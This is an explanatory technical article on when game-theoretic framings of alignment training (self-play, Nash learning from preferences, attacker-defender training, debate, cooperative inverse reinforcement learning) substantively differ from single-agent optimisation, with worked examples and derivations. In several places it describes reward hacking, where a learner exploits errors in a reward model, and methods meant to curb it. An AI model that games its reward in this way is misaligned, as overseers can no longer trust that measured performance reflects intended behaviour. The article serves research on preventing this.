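# When game-theoretic framings of alignment training are substantive and when they are decorative

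## Alignment training described as a game

In alignment training, developers take a language model that can already continue text and adjust it to behave as they intend, for example by answering the question, declining certain requests and getting its facts right. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In recent years researchers have recast many such methods as games. A model plays against its earlier self, an attacker against a defender, or a debater against a critic, and the contest is supposed to produce a well-behaved model.

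Some of these games affect how the trained model behaves. Others could be replaced with an ordinary optimisation problem that has a single learner and produces the same model. Telling the two apart requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### One learner, one objective

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in this way is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Agents usually take a long series of actions, each of which changes the situation they face next. But in the standard setup for language models, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action and receives a single score, and the response does not influence the next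 prompt. Nothing in this environment reacts to the policy, whereas a second player would.

The pipeline has three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers to instructions. Next they collect human comparisons and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores individual responses. Then they train the model itself to produce responses that score well. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert reports about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training, alongside imitation and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

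*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. They did so because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, and bad ones can lead to reward hacking, in which the learner raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measure.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

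$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Because each response gets a single score, the model cannot represent a preference cycle, where people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

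The third step then solves the following problem, here in the notation of *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this step. The penalty is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and lowering it lets the model gain more reward, including reward that exists only because the reward model is wrong.

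Only the policy learns in this problem, because developers have already trained the reward model and keep it fixed. Training one policy on one objective, with no other learner, is single-agent optimisation, and it is the baseline for judging every game below.

### What a second player adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how the choices of several rational players together produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result. Each player's payoff is a number for how good the result is for that player, and it depends on what every player does.

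In rock-paper-scissors, a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The two players' payoffs always add to zero, so the game is zero-sum. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper averages 0.25, because it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy with the highest average payoff against that particular opponent.

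In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that a player favours paper will switch to scissors. The only stable arrangement is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, because then neither can gain by changing. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only their own. This differs in kind from the solution of an ordinary optimisation problem. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* describes it as a fixed point, because there is no static environment in which a player could find the best action in one sweep.

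Many alignment games have payoffs that add to one instead of zero. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), if a fraction $r$ of the judge's votes go to the model that wrote the solution, the critic gets $1-r$. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best choice, so the equilibria are the same.

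Self-play means training a model against itself or its own earlier versions. *SPADE* (2026) traces the use of self-play in AI to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. With language models, the same model often plays both sides. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of weights for both sides of a board game, and a prompt specifies which side the model is playing.

Self-play may not reach the equilibrium. If a rock-paper-scissors player keeps switching to the best response against its own last version, it cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without end. Its average play over time is the equilibrium mixture, but its current play never is. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) that no learning rule meeting a short list of basic requirements leads to Nash equilibria in every game. Training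 can still converge in particular games, and convergence has been proved for several preference games. But a claim that training reaches the equilibrium needs its own evidence, beyond evidence of what the equilibrium is.

### The methods, and how common the label is

Four families of method come up again and again:

- Self-play on demonstrations, whose standard example is SPIN. The opponent writes imitations of human-written answers and the main player learns to tell them from the real ones. In a successor method, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes both as versions of the same language model, with the opponent updated to mislead the main player as well as it can.
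- Nash learning from human feedback. A preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that people prefer the first, replaces the score for single responses. Training looks for a policy at the equilibrium of the game in which each side tries to have its response preferred.
- Attacker-defender training. One player writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the other learns to answer them safely.
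- Debate. One player proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge, often a weaker model, decides who won.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, gives a sense of how widespread the game framing is. It lists 14 methods for learning from general human preferences and labels 13 of them two-player games. The exception is IPO, which trains a policy to beat a fixed distribution of responses. The survey gives the same label to 13 of the 16 methods it lists that are built on interaction between models. It does not call every method a game, however. It classifies 11 of 15 methods for reconciling groups with conflicting values, including one named after Nash's theory of bargaining, as plain optimisation.

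These counts show how researchers describe their methods, which is weak evidence about what the methods do. For example, the survey's table lists SPIN as a two-player game, but its text describes SPIN as "iterative self-distillation", meaning that a model learns from its own outputs. The main advantage of an equilibrium in a preference game is that, when there is no KL penalty, its policy wins at least half of all comparisons against any other policy. Of the 13 preference methods labelled as games, Cai and colleagues credit only COMAL with that guarantee. They also concede that in some areas the game-theoretic framework is "looser".

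### Optimum, data, dynamics

So does the second player change anything? It could do so in three places.

Framing training as a game could change the optimum, the policy that training aims at. In rock-paper-scissors, the target is to always play paper if the opponent always plays rock, but it is an even mixture of the three moves if the opponent adapts. Cai and colleagues criticize IPO on the same grounds, since a best response to a fixed set of rival answers isn't guaranteed to do well against a stronger rival.

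A game framing could change the data the model trains on. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one role, the Challenger, writes instructions and the other, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger's payoff rises when the Solver does badly, so the instructions should get harder as the Solver improves, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do whatever the training objective. The paper describes this as the dataset becoming a learning agent.

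Or it could change the dynamics, meaning the path of training and how stable it is. In the full recipe of *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and the defender take turns learning, ten steps at a time. Cutting each turn to a single step doesn't change the players or their payoffs, so it cannot change the equilibrium. Yet over three random seeds, more attacks succeeded against the trained defender on average. All the runs were stable, and the defender stayed about as helpful as before.

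A game framing is substantive if removing the second player would change the optimum, the data or the training dynamics. It is decorative if training one model on one objective would leave all three the same. The answer often differs among the three. For example, if human preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores, the highest-scoring response is the best one against any opponent, so the opponent does not affect the optimum. The opponent's responses may still supply new comparisons that an older dataset would lack. In that case the framing is decorative with respect to the optimum but substantive with respect to the data, and a dispute over whether the training is "really" a game can't be resolved without specifying which is at issue.

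### Taking the opponent away

The experimental test is an ablation, in which one part of a method is removed or disabled and the model is trained again for comparison. For a game, that part is the opponent. A frozen opponent still plays but no longer learns, so it becomes part of the environment and training becomes single-agent optimisation again. A random opponent keeps the format of the game but plays without skill. If the opponent is absent, the model trains alone on whatever reward is left.

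The clearest example comes from training models to play games rather than from alignment training. Liu and colleagues trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on other games and on mathematics and reasoning questions. Training collapsed with random opponents. With a frozen commercial model, Gemini, as the opponent, the learner improved for a while and then levelled off, whereas self-play kept improving. The results on the outside benchmarks favour an opponent that adapts, but the win rates are weaker evidence. Against Gemini, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% to 62.5% over training, while the self-play model stayed between 50% and 53% against its own version from 16 steps before. Liu and colleagues interpret the first result as exploitation and the second as continued learning, but a model that had stopped learning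 would also score about 50% against its recent self.

Experiments in which one player sets tasks for another also show that an opponent that keeps training can matter. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), freezing the player that proposes tasks lowered the overall score by 2.1 points, and freezing both the proposer and the solver that gives it feedback lowered it by 3.2. In *Search Self-play* (2025), training both sides likewise beat the fixed-opponent variants. Both papers are about building capable agents, so they don't establish whether such an opponent matters in any given alignment method.

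The answer also depends on what one measures. *GIFT* (2026) reports that training on tic-tac-toe against a different opponent raised the success rate at the game from 46% to 75%. Scores on general benchmarks changed much less and in both directions, with mathematics falling from 25.8 to 22.4. The choice of opponent would seem decisive if one measured only success at tic-tac-toe.

Few ablations cleanly isolate the effect of the opponent. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compares four ways of choosing opponents on a mathematics benchmark, with scores from 0.861 to 0.878, against 0.857 for a model trained alone. But three of the four ran for 2 rounds of training and the fourth for 8, and the paper warns that their final scores are not directly comparable. Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with and without an opposing critic, using the same starting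 model and the same frozen judge. But when they added the critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and spent half of each batch on the critic's role. Both changes would be expected to slow the solver down.

An ablation also can't show whether the training target has changed, which has to be determined mathematically. It compares models after a finite amount of training, when neither has reached its optimum, so a difference between them could come from the data or the training dynamics even if the target is the same.

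## When a second player can be removed from the mathematics

A second player can be removed from a training problem in four cases: its behaviour never changes, its choices don't affect what the other player should do, it shares the other player's payoff, or its best reply is a formula that can be substituted into the other player's objective. Below, $u(y,y')$ is the first player's payoff when it produces response $y$ and the second player produces $y'$. The formulas omit the prompt because including it would not change the arguments.

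### An opponent that never changes

If the opponent always follows the same policy $\mu$, one can average over its responses in advance:

$$r_\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[u(y,y')\big], \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\mu(y)\big].$$

The problem on the right has one learner and an ordinary reward. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time, a learner would end up with the same policy whether it played the actual games or received only the average payoff of each move.

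The same holds for games with many steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if all the other players follow fixed policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem whose solution is the best response to those policies. This is true even if the other players have memory, as long as that memory is included in the state. If the learner can't see the memory, part of the state is hidden, but there is still only one learner.

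The result fails as soon as the opponent learns. Once the opponent switches to scissors, the average payoffs change and the learner has a different problem to solve. Researchers often justify using single-agent algorithms in games by treating the other players as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the opponents are frozen, but not in any run where everyone learns at once.

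### A payoff that separates

Now let the opponent learn, but suppose that each response has a score and the payoff is the difference between the two scores, $u(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$. The average payoff splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[u(y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[r(y')].$$

The first player controls only the first term, and the second player controls only the second. Suppose three responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. They earn 2, 1 and 0 against an opponent that always produces C, and 0, −1 and −2 against one that always produces A. A is the best choice both times, because changing the opponent only adds the same constant to every payoff. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call such games transitive in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, and note that any fixed opponent leads to the same solution.

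Alignment games usually charge both players a KL penalty as well. *Faster WIND* (2024) studies such a game with win probabilities as payoffs. With a difference in scores in their place, the game becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_\mu \; F(\pi) - F(\mu), \qquad F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$F$ is the standard RLHF objective. The second player minimises $-F(\mu)$, which means that it maximises $F$ too, so both players are solving the RLHF problem and neither needs to know what the other is doing. To find the solution, define

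$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and putting this into $F$ gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use $\pi^*$, the optimal policy in single-agent RLHF. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each and $\beta = 1$, the equilibrium probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving $\beta$ changes them to about 87%, 12% and 2%.

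An opponent that doesn't change the optimum can still affect the training dynamics. Balduzzi and colleagues also consider games in which the chance of winning is a logistic function of the rating difference, as in chess. A player then improves fastest in the same direction against every opponent, but the size of the gradient depends on the rating gap. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 between equals and about 0.007 for a player with a lead of five points, so a learner far ahead of a fixed opponent gets almost no signal. Self-play avoids this by keeping the opponent's rating close to the learner's. With a KL penalty, using win probabilities instead of score differences as payoffs can also shift the equilibrium.

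### A payoff that both players share

If both players receive the same payoff $U(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, the best they can do together is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\, \pi_2} \; U(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

and a single planner that chooses for both of them faces one optimisation problem. Garrido-Merchán illustrates what this leaves out with a game in which each of two players picks one of three actions and both receive the number in the cell:

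| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| First player: 2 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| First player: 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner picks the top left cell and collects 10. Two separate learners end up with 4. Early in training, when each learner's partner is still choosing at random, the first action earns −3.33 on average, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33, so both learners move towards the third action and stay there. Neither can then gain by changing alone, so they have reached an equilibrium, but not the best one.

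Merging the players preserves the best achievable result, but it changes the path of training and may change where training ends up. Merging is also possible only if the developer controls both players, and in the best-known alignment game with a shared payoff, one player is a human.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's goals by watching them act and assuming that they choose good actions for those goals. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot, and proposed the game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. Both players receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions, and $\theta$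 describes what the human values. Both see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees $\theta$.

The game becomes a single-agent problem if a coordinator replaces the two players. The coordinator sees only what both players can see, so it doesn't know $\theta$. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a table that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for the true $\theta$, and the coordinator observes that action and updates its beliefs about $\theta$ before the next step. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting when part of the state is hidden.

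Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the hidden state needs only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ values, one for each combination of a world state and a possible $\theta$. In most cooperative games with private information, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player has observed. The robot therefore loses nothing by basing its actions only on the current state and its current beliefs about $\theta$.

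The reduced problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many tables to choose from. With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to remove this exponential factor while preserving optimality.

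The game is still worth stating when a single-agent problem gives the same optimum, because a more obvious reduction to one agent gives a worse answer. That reduction assumes that the human acts as an expert would when working alone. The human is then a fixed part of the environment, and the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But the human's best response to that robot usually differs from expert behaviour.

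Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and at the start the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot concludes that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

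In the equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At these two points, 92 items of the preferred kind are worth 51, the same as the outcome of making one of each. An expert would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The game therefore changes the optimum, but averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this example have a preference strong enough for expert behaviour to reveal it.

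The gain is clearer when acting well reveals little about the reward. In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a demonstrator steer a robot around a grid with several areas of high reward, then had the robot act alone. A demonstrator acting as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest. One acting as a teacher visited more than one good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward afterwards. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows that teaching helps the robot, but not that people would teach this way.

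*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of such games where the difference is starker. If the human chooses actions to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them that way, it learns the goal in a single step. Standard inference from behaviour is limited because some actions serve several goals equally well, and the robot can tell those goals apart only by treating the actions as intended to teach.

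The coordinator's obvious weakness is that nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent actors would arrive at matching policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates this coordination problem from the difficulty of the computation in a repeated version of the game. Even if one planner chose both policies, no efficient algorithm could guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best achievable reward, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

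Coordination is another problem. When the human and the assistant learn separately over $T$ rounds, their total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Both shortfalls become negligible per round as $T$ grows, but a planner controlling both players wouldn't need the code.

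### An adversary whose best reply is a formula

Suppose the second player is a real adversary, but one can calculate its best reply to anything the first player does. Then one can substitute that reply into the objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_z \; \phi(\pi, z) = \max_\pi \; \phi\big(\pi, z^*(\pi)\big), \qquad z^*(\pi) = \arg\min_z \phi(\pi, z).$$

As a toy example, suppose a learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 10 and earns 4 per unit. An adversary can cut the rate by $z$, but must give the learner $z^2/2$ in return. The learner's payoff is $x(4-z) + z^2/2$. The adversary minimizes this by choosing $z = x$, and substituting that gives $4x - x^2/2$. A penalty of $x^2/2$ has replaced the adversary's move. The learner's best choice is now $x = 4$, whereas without an adversary it would be 10.

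Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, apply this to reward hacking. Because a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in the data, they let an adversary choose the reward model. The adversary tries to make the policy's responses look bad, but it also has to fit the human comparisons:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \Big\{ \eta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(y')] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big) + \mathcal{L}_D(r) \Big\}.$$

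Here $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how pessimistic the adversary is. Lowering a response's score raises this loss a lot where the data clearly show that the response is better, but not at all where there are no data. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is needed because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without it, the adversary could lower every score by the same amount and leave the loss unchanged.

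Playing this game directly would mean training a reward model and a language model against each other. Four steps make that unnecessary:

1. Swap the order, so that the reward model comes first and the policy replies. Swapping is legitimate if the set of allowed reward models is compact and has a convexity property, which linear reward models satisfy, for example.
2. Solve for the policy. For a given $r$, it faces the standard RLHF problem, so its best reply is $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z_r$, and the value of that reply is $\beta \log Z_r$.
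3. Turn the formula around, so that the policy expresses the reward: $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z_r$.
4. Put this back into the objective. The $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and so does everything else that doesn't depend on the policy.

The result is a loss for a single language model:

$$\min_\pi \; \Big\{ \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big] + \mathcal{L}_D\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big) \Big\}.$$

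The first term is an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the language model to imitate the baseline responses. In the experiments, these were the responses that people or the labelling model had preferred. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once b has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c. A policy that produces c, the worst response, half the time can therefore still minimize the loss. The added supervised term rules this out by pushing the probability of a to 1.

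In theory, the trained policy's shortfall from any policy that the data cover well shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The experimental gains over DPO are modest. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56% and 54% of cases. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so both are within sampling error of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.15% to 23.28% in one series and from 15.36% to 15.51% in the other.

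Preferred responses also kept a higher probability during training than under DPO, but a term that directly rewards their probability would have this effect even if it hadn't been derived from a game. Liu, Lu and colleagues mention two other groups that had combined a preference loss with a supervised one without this theory. The experiments didn't include a version with a real adversary, so they don't test the equivalence, which depends on the convexity condition that neural networks of a fixed size don't generally meet. The game provides a reason for the supervised term and a guarantee under stated conditions.

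Substitution also works in reverse. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from a single learner with a KL penalty and show that it is equivalent to a game. In the notation used here, for a single response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \Delta] + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big(e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} - 1\big) \Big\}.$$

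An imagined adversary subtracts $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response, and the last term penalizes large subtractions. The adversary's best reply is $\Delta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which lowers the reward of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference and raises the reward of those that are less likely. For responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, all three have an adjusted reward of about 1.31 at the optimum, so shifting probability among them does not change the expected adjusted reward.

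This rewriting shows which errors in the reward a KL penalty protects against. It also means that ordinary RLHF, with one learner and a frozen reward model, can be written as a two-player zero-sum game. A game formulation is therefore no evidence that a method needs a second player.

### Irrelevant players and eliminated players

A player is irrelevant if its behaviour during training never changes what the other player should do. A fixed opponent is irrelevant because its behaviour doesn't change, so it can be left out once the reward includes the average payoffs against it. If payoffs are separable, an opponent can change its behaviour without changing the other player's optimum.

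An eliminated player still affects the objective, even though one can work out its best reply and train without it. One can test whether a player matters by deleting it without putting anything in its place. In the separable game, the optimum stays at $\pi^*$. In the toy example, the learner goes from 4 back to 10. In the pessimistic reward game, the supervised term disappears, leaving plain DPO and its tolerance for the worst response.

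Whether a game with an eliminated player is decorative depends on what it is compared with. The pessimistic adversary changes the optimum relative to plain DPO, but if the supervised loss has already been added to DPO, simulating the adversary would not change the optimum further, and anyone who has the formula can ignore the game. Even a three-player game can sometimes reduce to one learner. A partner with a shared payoff fits neither case, because the merged learner still has to choose that partner's actions.

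### Why self-play can't maximise its own score

When a model plays against itself, it is tempting to describe training as maximising its win rate. This can't be right, as the following argument shows. Let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the probability that $\pi$'s response beats $\mu$'s. One of the two must win, so, as Cai and colleagues note, $J(\pi,\mu) + J(\mu,\pi) = 1$. Setting $\mu = \pi$ gives

$$J(\pi, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

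An excellent model and a terrible one both win half their games against themselves. If $\theta$ now stands for the model's weights, the gradient through both copies is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta) = \underbrace{\nabla_1 J}_{\text{as first player}} + \underbrace{\nabla_2 J}_{\text{as second player}} = 0.$$

Suppose response A beats response B 80% of the time, and the two players choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first player's win rate is $0.5 + 0.3(p - q)$. Raising $p$ alone increases this win rate at a rate of 0.3, but raising $p$ and $q$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

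The remedy is to hold the opponent fixed at each step. Training computes $\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\theta_t})$, where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and the opponent is a frozen copy of the policy, then updates the copy before the next step. In the example, this gives a gradient of 0.3 towards A for any value of $q$. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this setup for its self-play updates, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) defines self-play as gradient ascent against another player that uses the same policy. For general game playing, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the objective separately for each seat, because the return averaged over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero.

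Careless code can remove the game's effect on training. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if one output is scored in both roles of a zero-sum game, and both scores go into the same group, the game's contribution to the gradient is exactly zero in every batch. The output earns $r$ in one role and $-r$ in the other, so the two updates cancel. The theorem doesn't apply when the two sides are separate copies of the policy or have separate groups.

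Each step of self-play is a single-agent problem with a fixed opponent, but the problem changes from one step to the next. If payoffs separate, every problem has the same solution, whatever the opponent. If they don't, the steps may not add up to progress on any single objective, and in rock-paper-scissors they can cycle.

The self-play score does not show which is happening. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that a return describes a pair of policies, not either one alone. In one of his examples, a player earns 6.7 against a particular opponent, although no policy can guarantee more than 4.7 against an opponent who replies as well as possible.

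### When preferences require a second learner

These conditions leave open how often learning from human comparisons needs a game. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reduce the problem to ones that reinforcement learning can already solve. The need for a game depends on whether a hidden reward underlies the comparisons.

If a reward function underlies people's preferences, one learner is enough. Wang and colleagues place an interface between a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the people giving feedback. When the algorithm requests the reward for some behaviour, the interface checks all the reward functions still consistent with the answers so far. If these give roughly the same value, the interface returns a value without asking anyone. Otherwise, it has people compare the behaviour repeatedly with one fixed example and converts the win rate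 into a reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one.

The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with real rewards, and the number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward might be, not on how long training lasts. The fixed example is the only opponent in the procedure.

This reduction requires knowing how differences in reward turn into choices, and those choices have to be somewhat noisy. If people always picked the better option, their answers would reveal the order of the options but not how much their rewards differ. Suppose that good, middling and bad outcomes have rewards of 1, $m$ and 0. Someone who always picks the better outcome gives the same answers whether $m$ is 0.4 or 0.6. But an even gamble between good and bad is worth 0.5, so it is better than the middling outcome in the first case and worse in the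 second. The order would be enough to find the single best response to a prompt, but not for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the optimal probabilities depend on the size of the differences in reward.

If no hidden reward explains the comparisons, as when preferences form a cycle, there may be no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead look for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. They find it by building a two-player game in which each player acts in its own copy of the environment and only the final comparison connects them. Each player's equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

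Even here, single-agent methods are sometimes enough. If people judge only the final outcome, each player can separately run an algorithm designed for one learner whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. One player receives 1 for winning the comparison and 0 for losing it, and the other receives the opposite. This produces an approximate von Neumann winner, provided that the algorithm's average regret (its shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight) tends to zero. If people judge the whole course of behaviour, Wang and colleagues instead use an algorithm built to find equilibria. But if a hidden reward exists and the environment involves no chance, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward, and the second learner does not change the optimum.

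## Self-play on human demonstrations

The simplest training data for alignment are demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate them. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPIN to get more out of the same demonstrations once imitation has stopped helping. The model learns to distinguish the demonstrated answers from those its previous version generated, without new demonstrations or preference judgments.

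### The loss

SPIN's loss has the same form as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO relies on the formula that expresses the reward through the optimal RLHF policy, $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. In the difference between two rewards $Z$ cancels, so the loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss for the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

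Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely than under the reference policy. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

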